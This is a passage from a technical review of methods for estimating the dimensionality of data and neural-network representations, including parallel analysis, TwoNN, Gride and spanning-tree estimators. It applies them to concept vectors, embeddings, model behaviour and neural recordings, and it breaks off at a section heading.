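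Dobriban and Owen first remove the randomness. Their deterministic parallel analysis computes the variance of each column and uses the generalised Marchenko–Pastur law to find the edge that independent columns with those variances would have. This is also faster than shuffling. The user can require a factor to exceed the edge by a safety margin, such as 5%. But the edge in this example is still 10.4, so shadowing remains.

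They counter it by deflation. When a component passes, the analyst subtracts it from the data, recomputes the column variances and the edge, and tests the next component against the new edge. The table applies this to the running example.

| Component | Predicted eigenvalue | Edge without deflation (strongest variance 100) | Edge without deflation (strongest variance 1,000) | Edge with deflation |
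|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 104 or 1,004 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 10.4 or 20.5 |
| Second | 24.2 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 9.3 |
| Third | 10.8 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 9.0 |
| Fourth | 9.1 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 8.9 |
| Largest noise eigenvalue | about 8.8 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 8.8 |

After the first subtraction, the strength of the strongest direction no longer matters. The third direction passes easily and the fourth passes in most samples. But each subtraction also removes some noise, so the edge ends up slightly too low, and a component of pure noise passes about half the time, as the last row shows. Dobriban and Owen warn of such cascades, in which each accepted factor lowers the threshold for the next.

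Their final version therefore raises the threshold and keeps a factor only if subtracting it makes the estimate of the signal more accurate. This resembles the Gavish–Donoho threshold from the previous section, which keeps two directions in the running example. On genetic data from the Human Genome Diversity Project, Dobriban and Owen judged that ordinary, deterministic and deflated parallel analysis all chose too many factors. The version with the raised threshold seemed more accurate but conservative.

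Jha (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, proposes a different fix, which is to replace each entry with its rank within its column and run parallel analysis on the ranks. In a simulation with 2,000 rows, 200 columns and twelve equally strong factors, making one factor six times as strong raised the singular values of the shuffled data. Noise with occasional extreme values also raised them.

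Ranking should help with extreme values, because no rank can be larger than the number of rows. It would not fix the shadowing in the running example. Ranking gives every column the same variance, which brings the edge of the shuffled data back to about 9. But when the strongest variance is 1,000, ranking also shrinks the later eigenvalues by a factor of about 2.3, and the third direction stays hidden.

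### Predicting entries that were held out

Bi-cross-validation chooses the number of factors by prediction, without simulating noise. The analyst splits the rows and the columns into two groups each, which divides the matrix into four blocks:

X = [A B; C D].

The analyst hides block A, approximates D by its first k components, and predicts A as B·Dₖ⁺·C, where Dₖ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the approximation. This works because the other blocks of a low-rank matrix determine the hidden one. For example, in the rank-one matrix with rows (6, 3) and (4, 2), the hidden 6 equals 3 × 4 / 2. The analyst repeats this with different blocks hidden and picks the k with the smallest average error. A k that is too small misses real structure, and one that is too large adds noise from the other blocks to the prediction.

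Art Owen and Jingshu Wang developed this approach for choosing the number of factors in 2016. Like the Gavish–Donoho threshold, it is designed for accurate reconstruction, so it would probably choose two directions in the running example. Dobriban notes that parallel analysis was among the most accurate methods even by this criterion. Correlated noise is a problem here too, because components that contain only noise will improve the prediction if the errors in hidden coordinates resemble those in visible ones.

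### What to randomise in a concept set

Horn's random data represent people whose answers to different items are unrelated. It is less clear what random data should represent when the rows are concepts. The table lists four possibilities.

| Null | What it preserves | What an eigenvalue above it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions in place of the concept vectors | Number and length of the vectors | The vectors are more aligned than random ones |
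| Values shuffled within each coordinate | The distribution of each coordinate | The coordinates vary together across concepts |
| Texts shuffled between concepts before averaging | Correlations between coordinates and texts per concept | The concepts differ by more than random groups of the same texts |
| Fresh prompts for each concept, and the difference between the old and new vectors | The errors of the actual vectors | The direction varies more than a change of prompts would explain |

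The first two nulls are easy to reject, because activations have correlated coordinates whatever the texts are about.

For the third null, the analyst has to shuffle the texts' concept labels before averaging the texts into concept vectors, because swapping the labels of finished vectors only reorders the rows of X and leaves every eigenvalue unchanged. For vectors that contrast a concept with its opposite, they can shuffle texts between the two sides.

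Shuffled texts still carry the differences between concepts, so some signal leaks into this null. If each concept vector in the running example is an average over 20 texts, the shuffled vectors have a variance of 1 + 99/20, or about 6, along the strongest direction, and the largest null eigenvalue is about 10.8. With 50 or more texts per concept, the leaked signal falls below the detection threshold. Subtracting each concept's average from its texts before shuffling removes almost all of it.

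The fourth null uses the same idea as the half-differences in the previous section. It tests whether a direction is more than estimation error, which is what most researchers want to know. As before, errors common to both versions of a vector count as signal.

None of the four nulls tests whether a particular list of concepts is special. If emotion vectors have three dimensions above the noise, a random list of words might have three as well. Testing whether emotions are unusually low-dimensional requires an equal number of concept vectors for arbitrary words, built the same way.

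### Random baselines for embeddings

*semanticfa* (Yanitski and Westbury, 2026) presents a software package that uses the first of these nulls. The package applies factor analysis to questionnaires without using any responses. A language model turns each item into an embedding, here a vector for a whole sentence, and the package analyses the cosines between these vectors. The items take the place of the concepts.

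The main example uses a 50-item personality questionnaire, with ten items for each of the Big Five traits, and 4,096-coordinate embeddings from the model Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The retention rules gave different numbers of factors.

| Rule | Factors |
|---|---|
| Parallel analysis with random vectors | 5 |
| Exploratory graph analysis, which counts clusters in a network of items | 5 |
| Kaiser rule | 6 |
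| Empirical Kaiser criterion, which adjusts the cutoff for sample size | 6 |
| Total entropy fit index, which rewards cleanly separated groups | 2 |
| Minimum average partial test, which removes components until the remaining correlations are smallest | 10 |

The package takes the most common answer among the first five rules and chooses the smaller number in a tie. This gives five factors, as Big Five theory predicts. With smaller versions of the embedding model, parallel analysis found three and four factors. Yanitski and Westbury chose the largest version for their main analysis because it was the only one for which parallel analysis and exploratory graph analysis agreed on five, so the match with theory is not independent evidence. The first random eigenvalue, which the first eigenvalue of the real data must exceed, also fell from 1.50 with 1,024 coordinates to 1.23 with 4,096, because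 random vectors are closer to perpendicular in a larger space.

Yanitski and Westbury themselves call the random baseline weak. Every pair of items had a cosine between 0.39 and 0.94, while random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost unrelated, so beating the baseline shows little more than that the items are not random vectors. They note that a related study by Artur Pokropek compared its models with randomly chosen words from the same body of text, which keep the similarity that all real words share.

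The baseline can also be too strict for the later factors, because of shadowing. The first eigenvalue was 29.6 out of a total of 50 and mostly reflects what all the items have in common. The other 49 eigenvalues average only 0.42, but the package still compares them with random vectors whose eigenvalues average 1. If the analyst subtracted the first component and rescaled the baseline, the edge would fall from 1.23 to about 0.5, and the ten largest eigenvalues, the smallest of which is 0.70, would all exceed it. Allowing for correlated coordinates would raise the edge again. If only 200 of the 4,096 coordinates were independent, the edge would be about 0.94 and six eigenvalues would pass. The count of five therefore depends on a null that accounts for neither the shared component nor the correlations.

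Luis Garrido and colleagues reported in 2025 that parallel analysis fails badly on embeddings. As Yanitski and Westbury describe the study, a language model wrote items for six facets of personality, and the researchers assembled 500 simulated sets of items. Parallel analysis and the Kaiser rule, both based on principal components, found too many dimensions and never recovered the intended number. Exploratory graph analysis recovered it in 43.4% of the sets, and in almost all of them after the researchers removed redundant and unstable items. Golino (2026), in *Optimizing the Landscape of LLM Embeddings with Dynamic Exploratory Graph Analysis*, cites this result as a reason to prefer network methods.

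"Too many" means more than the six facets the language model was asked to write about. Near-paraphrases form their own small clusters, and embeddings also reflect wording. In Yanitski and Westbury's example, one of the five factors consisted entirely of items describing the absence of something, such as not talking a lot. Such extra components can be real features of the embeddings without matching any trait. The study therefore shows that parallel analysis is a poor way to recover the categories an author had in mind, but it is weaker evidence about whether the extra directions are noise.

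Ordinary questionnaire data can produce the same surplus. Yanitski and Westbury ran a conventional parallel analysis on the answers of 874,434 people to the 50 items and found ten factors. They suggest that with so many respondents, even very small factors exceed the random baseline.

### Counting the dimensions of model behaviour

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, applied parallel analysis to model behaviour. They pushed three language models towards one trait at a time, such as narcissism or cooperation, using system prompts, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They then measured how far 19 traits had changed. They arranged the changes in a table with a row for each successful run and a column for each trait, and subtracted the average change for each method.

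With 73 to 89 runs per model, parallel analysis at the 95th percentile supported three factors for Qwen3.5-9B, three for its base version and four for Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Hunter and colleagues kept three factors for every model. When they used only the fine-tuning runs that increased a trait, which left 14 to 18 runs per model, the same procedure supported only one or two factors.

The noise edge explains much of the difference. For 19 unrelated traits with variance 1, it is 2.1 to 2.3 with 73 to 89 runs but 4.1 to 4.7 with 14 to 18 runs. To be counted, a component had to hold about 12% of the variance in the larger data sets and up to 25% in the smaller ones. The smaller sets also contain only one method, so the models may really have varied in fewer ways. Repeating the analysis on random subsets of 14 to 18 runs from all the methods would separate the two explanations.

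The count of three or four may be too high, because the runs are not independent. Hunter and colleagues found that system prompts and fine-tuning have similar side effects when they target the same trait, with a rank correlation of 0.58. Random matrices with 89 independent rows therefore set too low a baseline. If the 89 runs were equivalent to only 30 independent ones, the edge would be 3.2 instead of 2.1. A stricter null would shuffle the runs in blocks, one for each target trait.

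## What do nearest-neighbour estimates of intrinsic dimension measure?

Doubling the radius of a neighbourhood doubles the number of data points inside it on a straight line, quadruples the number on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by 2^m in m dimensions. Nearest-neighbour methods estimate m from this rate of growth. A small piece of a curved surface is almost flat, so curvature hardly affects the estimate if the neighbourhoods are small.

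### TwoNN

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known method, TwoNN, in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It needs only two distances for each point, r₁ to the nearest neighbour and r₂ to the second nearest, and estimates the dimension from their ratio, μ = r₂/r₁.

Suppose the points around some centre have constant density in m dimensions. Exactly one of them lies closer to the centre than the second neighbour does, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/x of the centre is the ratio of two volumes, x^(−m). That is also the chance that μ is at least x, so

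P(μ ≤ x) = 1 − x^(−m).

The density has cancelled out, so crowded and sparse regions give the same distribution of ratios.

The mean of ln μ is therefore 1/m, so the simplest estimate of m is one divided by the sample mean of ln μ. Facco and colleagues instead sort the ratios, plot −ln(1 − F) against ln μ, where F is the fraction of ratios up to μ, and fit a line through the origin. The slope of the line is their estimate of m. They discard the largest 10% of the ratios because a few extreme ones can distort the fit. For 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, the slope was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 after trimming. For a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, it was 2.01 either way.

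The ratios approach 1 quickly as the dimension m grows. The table gives the median ratio, 2^(1/m), and the distance within which a point at the centre of a ball of radius 1 has one neighbour on average, n^(−1/m), if n points fill the ball evenly.

| Dimension m | Median μ | First neighbour, n = 200 | First neighbour, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 1.414 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
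| 5 | 1.149 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1.072 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 1.014 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Adding 0.004 to the median ratio changes the estimate by less than 1% at dimension 2, but at dimension 50 it raises the ratio from 1.014 to 1.018 and lowers the estimate from 50 to 39. The last two columns show where such errors come from. TwoNN assumes that the density is constant out to the second neighbour, but in 50 dimensions, even with 10,000 points, the nearest neighbour is most of the way to the edge of the data.

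### More neighbours and larger scales

Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel proposed a maximum-likelihood estimator in 2004 that uses k neighbours. If Tᵢ is the distance to the i-th neighbour, the estimate at one point is

m̂ = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ ln(T_k/Tᵢ) ]^(−1),

where the sum runs over the first k − 1 neighbours. If the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.6, the logarithms are 0.47, 0.29 and 0.06, their mean is 0.27, and the estimate is 3.6. Analysts usually average the reciprocals of these estimates over all points and then invert the result. With k = 2, this gives the simple version of TwoNN above. A larger k makes the estimate steadier, but the density must then be constant over a larger region.

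Gride, which Francesco Denti and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces r₂/r₁ with the ratio of the 2k-th to the k-th neighbour distance. For constant density, this ratio has the distribution

f(μ) = m(μ^m − 1)^(k−1) / (B(k,k) · μ^(m(2k−1)+1)),

where B is the beta function, and the analyst picks the m that makes the observed ratios most likely. Setting k = 1 gives TwoNN. Raising k moves the measurement to a larger scale, so the analyst can plot the estimate against k and look for a range where it stays level.

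The scale matters because noise dominates at short distances. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points on a plane and added slight Gaussian noise in 20 other directions. Random subsets of about 1,000 points gave an estimate of 2. Larger subsets gave higher estimates because neighbouring points were close enough for the noise to affect the distances between them. More data therefore made the estimate worse as a measure of the plane's dimension, although TwoNN was correctly detecting the extra directions. Facco and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate on subsets of different sizes and trusting a value only if it holds over a range of them.

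In the running example, the signal alone has an intrinsic dimension of 5, but the noise fills all 800 coordinates, so the exact dimension of the noisy data is 800. Based on the distribution of distances, TwoNN should give very roughly 100 for the 200 rows. This estimate matches neither the signal's dimension nor the noisy data's, and it would change with the number of rows.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator both underestimate the dimension by more as the true dimension rises. By a rough calculation, TwoNN should return a little over 50 for 10,000 points from a round Gaussian cloud whose true dimension is 100, and about 190 when the true dimension is 1,000. Many papers therefore call their estimates lower bounds. With noisy data, though, the estimates are lower bounds on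 the dimension of signal and noise together, and can be far above the dimension of the signal alone.

### A theorem about layers

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the estimates fail even for comparing one layer of a network with another, because they rise where the exact dimension cannot. Estimates that were consistently too low could still be good enough for that comparison.

The exact dimension at a point p, here the pointwise dimension, is the power m for which the share of the data within distance r of p shrinks like r^m as r goes to zero. A map f is Lipschitz if it stretches no distance by more than a fixed factor L. Everything within r of p lands within Lr of f(p), so the share of the data within Lr of f(p) is at least as large as the share within r of p. If the dimension rose from m to m′, the share around f(p) would shrink like (Lr)^(m′), which falls below r^m for small enough r, however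 large L is. But the share around f(p) cannot be smaller than the share around p, so a Lipschitz map cannot raise the dimension.

Linear maps, the usual activation functions and normalisation layers are Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them. Standard attention is Lipschitz only if its inputs are bounded. Hard switches, such as sending each token to the k highest-scoring parts of a network, are not Lipschitz.

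Schulte and Rügamer then ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. They applied Gride to these activations at six scales, from the ratio of the distances to the second and first neighbours up to the ratio for the 64th and 32nd. In all three models the estimates rose in the early layers. They also rose in image networks, even when all the images came from a single category. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that such estimates are "not at all indicative" of the underlying dimension.

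This contradiction holds for the image networks because each layer's output depends only on the previous layer's output. The state of a prompt's last token also depends on earlier tokens, through attention. Suppose the states of two tokens are independent numbers s and t, and a layer copies s into an unused coordinate of the second token. The layer is Lipschitz and the pair (s, t) already had two dimensions, but the set of last-token states goes from one dimension to two. The theorem limits the dimension of the whole sequence of states, so a rise at the last token alone does not violate it.

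Their other argument about language models is broader. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only countably many finite prompts, and a deterministic network produces only countably many activations from them at each layer. Any countable set of points has an exact dimension of zero. The exact dimension is therefore zero at every layer of every language model, so estimating it would reveal nothing about a particular layer or model.

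### Stretching a ribbon

The theorem concerns the limit as r goes to zero, while the estimators work at the distance between neighbouring data points. For example, 200 points scattered at random on a ribbon 100 units long and 0.01 wide are about half a unit apart along its length. The width hardly affects the distances between them, so TwoNN gives about 1. Detecting the second dimension would take hundreds of thousands of points.

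If a layer then multiplies the ribbon's width by 1,000, the ribbon becomes 100 by 10, the same 200 points are about one unit from their nearest neighbours, and TwoNN gives about 2. The layer is linear and therefore Lipschitz, and the exact dimension is 2 before and after. The rise in the estimate from 1 to 2 still reflects a real change, because position across the ribbon now strongly affects which points are neighbours, whereas before it had almost no effect.

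So, given the theorem, a rising estimate cannot mean that the exact dimension is rising, but it can still mean that more directions matter at the scale of the sample. This number can be compared across layers if the prompts and the estimator stay the same. The comparison is more convincing if the difference between layers persists over several values of k and several sample sizes. The ranking of the layers is more reliable than the size of the differences between them, because the underestimation grows with the dimension.

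### Is the peak in the middle layers an abstraction phase?

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known interpretation of these layer profiles in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They applied Gride to the last token of 20-token passages in five models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates. The estimates were in the tens at most layers, with a clear peak. In four models the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23.

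They interpret the peak as the stage at which a model first forms an abstract representation of the text, and several of their results support this. When they shuffled the words of the text, the estimates stayed low in every layer. The peak developed during training in Pythia, the only model they followed through training. They also trained small classifiers on each layer. Around the peak, these became worse at recovering the length of a sentence or the presence of a particular word, and were most accurate at detecting swapped words and incoherent sentences. In OPT, where the peak comes in a later layer, these changes also came later.

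An earlier peak was also associated with better next-token prediction, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the position of the peak and the prediction error. This correlation was calculated from 15 combinations of five models and three collections of text, which are not independent cases. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, report that layers with a higher estimated dimension better predict people's brain responses to language.

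Schulte and Rügamer offer a more mundane explanation for the same profile. In the early layers, the distances to the first and second neighbours grow by about the same amount as the distances to the 32nd and 64th, which pushes the ratios towards 1 and the estimates up. They ruled out the number of coordinates as a cause because it is the same in every layer, and the average cosine between prompts because it barely changes. The length of the activations does grow, in a pattern similar to the neighbour distances.

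Multiplying every distance by 3 leaves every ratio unchanged, so length alone cannot explain a higher estimate. New, independent variation spread over many directions does raise the estimate, because it adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. If a typical point's first two neighbours are at squared distances 1 and 2, then μ is 1.41 and the estimate is about 2. Adding 3 to both gives 4 and 5, so μ falls to 1.12 and the estimate rises to about 6.

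Consistent with this, Schulte and Rügamer also found that the entropy of the eigenvalues (the logarithm of the entropy rank) rises and falls across the layers almost as the Gride estimates do. They therefore suggest that the estimates mainly reflect how the variance is distributed over straight directions.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. Cheng and colleagues say that the estimate depends on scale, and they chose k by looking for a plateau, so they were not measuring the limit to which the theorem applies. Their classifier results do not depend on the dimension estimates. But almost everything in a network changes with depth, so two curves that turn at about the same layer do not show that one explains the other. The best evidence that they are connected is the late peak in OPT, which is a single model. Cheng and colleagues call for experiments that remove layers or constrain their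 dimension, which would test the connection more directly.

Present evidence suggests that the middle layers spread different contexts over more directions than the early or late layers do, and that linguistic information becomes easier to extract at around the same depth. A simple control could show whether curvature plays any part. For each layer, an analyst could draw random Gaussian points with the same covariance as the activations and apply Gride to them. If the peak looked the same, the nearest-neighbour estimate would add no information beyond the eigenvalues.

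### A circle with an estimated dimension of 18.7

Few researchers test these estimators on data that resemble their own. Adly (2026) did so in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* before using them on small networks. The test data were 500 points on spheres of known dimension, from 1 to 8, placed in 32 coordinates with noise of size 0.05. TwoNN's estimates were about 2 to 18 times too high. For a true dimension of 1, it returned 18.7. The average error exceeded the 50% limit Adly had set beforehand, so Adly drew no conclusions from any of the networks' dimension estimates.

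The noise is large enough to explain the result. If the circle had a radius of 1, the 500 points would be about 0.013 apart along it. Independent noise of 0.05 in each of 32 coordinates moves two points apart by about 0.4, roughly 30 times as far. Each point's nearest neighbours were therefore those with similar noise, so TwoNN measured the noise. To detect the circle with 500 points, Adly would have needed noise about a hundred times smaller.

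### Spanning trees

Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026), in *IDEST*, criticise TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator for assuming that the points are independent random draws. When they placed up to 200 points at equal intervals along a helix, neither method recovered the correct dimension of one. TwoNN's estimate grew without limit because each point on an evenly spaced curve has two neighbours at almost the same distance, so μ is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to zero. Mordacq and colleagues also point out that tests of learned representations often have about as many samples as coordinates, while the theory assumes far more samples.

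Their alternative uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. For n random points in m dimensions, its total length grows like n^((m−1)/m). On a line segment, the tree runs from one end to the other, so extra points hardly lengthen it. On a square, n points have typical gaps of about 1/√n, so the total length grows like √n. The analyst computes the length for subsets of increasing size n, plots log length against log n, and converts the slope s into a dimension with m = 1/(1 − s). On the helix, this estimate converged to 1.

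The conversion from slope to dimension is very sensitive to small errors in high dimensions, as TwoNN's conversion is. A dimension of 50 corresponds to a slope of 0.98, but a measured slope of 0.97 would give 33.

Mordacq and colleagues tested the method on 33 image models trained without labels. Models with a lower estimated dimension tended to allow more accurate linear classification, with rank correlations of around −0.8. The estimate is therefore an easy way to rank image models, but the correlations don't show that the estimated dimensions are right, since a biased estimate can rank models just as well. The direction of the relationship also depends on the setting, as Cheng and colleagues found a weak tendency for better language models to have a higher peak in estimated dimension.

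In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026) applied an estimator of the same family to single texts, treating each token's final-layer activation as a point. Scientific writing had a dimension of about 8, encyclopedic writing about 9, and fiction and opinion about 10.5. They also ran four estimators on the same texts and found that the results were all correlated, with TwoNN deviating the most. Short texts gave unstable results, so they dropped those under 150 tokens, along with any whose estimate was unstable or fell outside the range from 2 to 18. These filters removed about a third of the collection and partly explain the narrow range of the remaining estimates.

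They also argue that texts with a local dimension of about 10 have a linear dimension of about 60. This would indicate strong curvature, but the evidence for it is weak. Sixty is the number of components whose share of the variance correlates best with the local dimension across texts, which does not show that a typical text needs 60 components.

### The Patnaik–Pearson dimension

Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, tries to derive a formula for the TwoNN estimate, starting from a Gaussian cloud with a different spread in each direction. The squared distance between two points in this cloud is a weighted sum of squared normal variables. Hadfield uses the Patnaik-Pearson method to approximate this sum by a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom, and finds that TwoNN should return about ν.

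That sum weights each direction by its variance, so ν should be the ordinary participation ratio of the eigenvalues. Hadfield's definition uses the singular values instead, which gives a larger number. In an example with 1,000 points in a plane, the Patnaik–Pearson dimension was 1.514 and TwoNN gave 1.942. A Patnaik–Pearson dimension of 1.514 corresponds to an ordinary participation ratio of about 1.15 for the same points.

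Hadfield describes the Patnaik–Pearson dimension as global and TwoNN as local. The example of a long, thin cloud in a plane supports this, because the cloud still looks two-dimensional from close up. But this difference makes the Patnaik–Pearson formula a poor substitute for TwoNN. The running example also suggests this. For its 200 rows, the participation ratio is about 55, the Patnaik–Pearson dimension would be about 170, and TwoNN should give around 100. When Hadfield followed token activations through BERT and a small distilled DeepSeek model, the Patnaik–Pearson dimension fell with depth. Since the measure depends only on the singular values, this result describes how evenly variance is spread, and it neither supports nor contradicts the peaks found with Gride.

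### Participation ratios in small neighbourhoods

Chun and colleagues, in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, compute a local version of the participation ratio. For each data point, they compute the ratio using only the points within some radius, weighted equally. They average the results over all data points, then repeat this with smaller radii. A small enough patch of a smooth surface is nearly flat, so its linear dimension should match the intrinsic dimension of the surface.

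Small patches contain few points, so this approach depends on the bias correction, which needs at least four points per patch. It can also use the two-trial noise correction, which TwoNN lacks.

Chun and colleagues tested this on artificial neurons that each responded to an input x with sin(x·w + b), where w and b were random, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. As they shrank the radius, the corrected estimate approached the true dimension of the inputs. The uncorrected local estimate was too low, and TwoNN's was much too high. On recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, the corrected estimate was again far below TwoNN's, but the true dimension of those data is unknown. The method takes more computation than TwoNN because it goes through many radii.

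Applying it to concept vectors would require two versions of each vector, computed from separate texts. If an analyst chooses neighbours by their positions in one of these versions, the chosen vectors tend to have similar errors in that version, and those errors no longer average zero. Using a third batch of texts only to choose the neighbours would avoid this.

### Why concept lists are poor samples

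A few hundred concept vectors are too few for any of these methods unless the dimension is very low. The first table shows that with 200 points in ten dimensions, the nearest neighbour is more than halfway to the edge of the data. A local patch would then include much of the concept set and any curvature the method was supposed to avoid. This is a much bigger problem than the 7% sampling error that TwoNN would have with 200 independent ratios.

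Estimation error is also larger relative to the distances between neighbours than to the lengths of the vectors. In the collection of Scherbakov and colleagues, independent versions of a vector built from 128 stories per side agree closely, with a cosine of about 0.92. If the vectors have length 1, the remaining error still contributes about 0.4 to the distance between any two of them (the squares of the error and the true distance add). The directions for warmth versus coldness and empathy versus indifference, whose cosine is 0.94, are only 0.35 apart. With 128 stories per side, whether these two were each other's nearest neighbours would depend largely on noise.

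The most serious problem is that somebody chose the concepts, and that choice affects the estimate. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle, each day's two nearest neighbours are equally far away, so every μ is 1 and TwoNN gives an infinite dimension. If every concept on a list has one near-synonym, and the next-nearest concept is ten times as far away, every μ is 10 and TwoNN gives 1/ln 10, or about 0.43, which is less than the dimension of a line.

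Nearest-neighbour methods are better suited to activations for individual texts than to concept vectors. Researchers can collect tens of thousands of these activations, which vary continuously enough for the distances between neighbours to be informative. The estimate then describes how texts vary within and between concepts, not how many dimensions a set of concept vectors has.

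## Why do the estimates disagree on the same data?

The running example has five real directions by construction, yet the methods described so far give answers from 1.6 to about 100.

| Measure | Answer | Reason for the difference from five |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio (PR), population | 76 | Noise makes up 86% of the variance and spreads over 800 directions |
| PR, 200 rows | 55 | Noise again, but the products of rows with themselves lower the result |
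| PR after subtracting the noise | 1.6 | One direction holds 78% of the signal variance |
| Stable rank | 9.3 | The total variance, mostly noise, is about nine times the largest eigenvalue |
| Noise edge | 3 or 4 | The fourth direction lies almost exactly at the edge, and the fifth is below the detection threshold |
| Parallel analysis with shuffled coordinates | 3 | Shuffling turns signal into extra noise, which raises the edge above the fourth direction |
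| Reconstruction threshold | 2 | The third direction is real, but keeping it at full size adds more error than it removes |
| TwoNN | roughly 100 | Noise dominates the distances between neighbours |

Only the noise edge, parallel analysis and the reconstruction threshold count individual directions, and more data would bring them closer to five. With 2,000 rows instead of 200, the noise edge would give five and the other two would give four, but the PR would move further from five, to about 74. Adding even more rows would leave the reconstruction threshold at four. The fifth direction has as much noise variance as signal variance, so keeping it at full size never improves the reconstruction.

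### A spectrum with no gap

Suppose instead that there is no noise and the variance along the i-th direction is 1/i, so the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The table gives the results for 4,096 and 8,192 directions.

| Measure | 4,096 directions | 8,192 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 8.9 | 9.6 |
| PR | 48 | 56 |
| Entropy rank | about 430 | about 660 |
| Components for 90% of the variance | about 1,680 | about 3,140 |
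| Exact rank | 4,096 | 8,192 |

These differences arise because any count smaller than the exact rank needs a cut-off, and this spectrum has no natural place for one. The 48th eigenvalue is only 2% larger than the 49th, and the 1,680th is only 0.06% larger than the next. On logarithmic axes the scree plot is a straight line, with no elbow to mark a cut-off. The exact rank is a true count, but it simply equals the number of coordinates. Noise and sampling do not contribute to the differences, because every figure is computed from the exact spectrum.

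Parallel analysis would still return a number, but that number would depend on the sample size. If the directions are spread evenly over the coordinates, it would keep a few dozen components with 200 rows and about 460 with unlimited rows. The limit is about 460 because that many directions have above-average variance.

The PR levels off as directions are added if the eigenvalues fall fast enough. For eigenvalues i^(−α), Recanatesi and colleagues show that it approaches ζ(α)²/ζ(2α) as the number of directions grows, where ζ(s) is the sum of 1/i^s over all positive integers i. With α = 2, the limit is 2.5. With α = 1, as in the table, ζ(α) is infinite and the PR keeps growing. The limit of 2.5 reflects how steeply the variance falls, even though infinitely many directions have nonzero variance.

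### A curve that bends through many directions

De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, studied a model of brain cells that each respond most strongly to one preferred angle. As the angle goes once around the circle, the cells' combined activity traces a closed curve, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. They proved that the eigenvalues are the Fourier transform of the function describing how the correlation between two cells falls as their preferred angles move apart. A narrow function has a wide Fourier transform, so cells with narrow responses produce a slowly decaying spectrum.

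If each cell's response is a bell curve whose standard deviation is a fraction σ of the circle, capturing 95% of the variance requires about 0.44/σ components, or 9 for σ = 0.05 and 44 for σ = 0.01. The same spectrum has a PR of about 0.40/σ and a stable rank of about 0.28/σ. All the linear measures therefore rise as the responses narrow, while a nearest-neighbour estimate stays at 1 if the points are dense enough and have little noise.

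Language models contain such curves too. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They averaged its activations for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. These 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six components held 95% of their variance. Replacing only the part of an activation in those six dimensions with the average for another count changed the predicted line breaks.

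The curve may bend because rippling through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts similar and most others apart. A straight line would need some very long vectors to keep 150 positions distinguishable, and giving each position its own perpendicular direction would use up 150 dimensions. A linear formula still predicted the count almost perfectly from the activations (R² = 0.985), so an accurate linear prediction does not show that a concept occupies a single straight direction. TwoNN would also fail on the 150 averages, as it does on any evenly spaced curve.

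Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, give an example where two methods agree by coincidence. They trained a small network to respond in the direction of a stimulus as soon as it appeared. Its activity should depend on two variables, the time since the trial began and the angle of the response. Parallel analysis gave 7 dimensions and TwoNN gave 7.03. Parallel analysis counted the straight directions that the curved surface extends into, whereas small-scale noise inflated the TwoNN estimate. After they thinned out the points, TwoNN gave 2.05. The maximum-likelihood estimate was 3.34. Their own method, which fits the distances between all pairs of points in small patches and discards patches that look curved or fit badly, gave 2.35.

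A nearest-neighbour estimate can also be much lower than a linear one when the data show no sign of curvature. Fadanni and colleagues also analysed the responses of about 10,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex to 2,800 images. About 1,200 components held 95% of the variance and the PR was about 140, but TwoNN gave about 55 in one recording and 30 in another. They found no sign of curvature in the patches, and their own method gave about 200. They attribute TwoNN's low values to its usual tendency to underestimate high dimensions.

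The same thing happens on flat synthetic recordings, where the true dimension is known. For recordings with 10 to 40 dimensions, TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator both gave estimates near 10 or below, while parallel analysis came much closer to the true number. *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings*, the source of these data, found that parallel analysis was the most accurate linear method and that counting the components needed to reach a fixed share of the variance was the least accurate of all the methods tested.

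### Well-separated clusters

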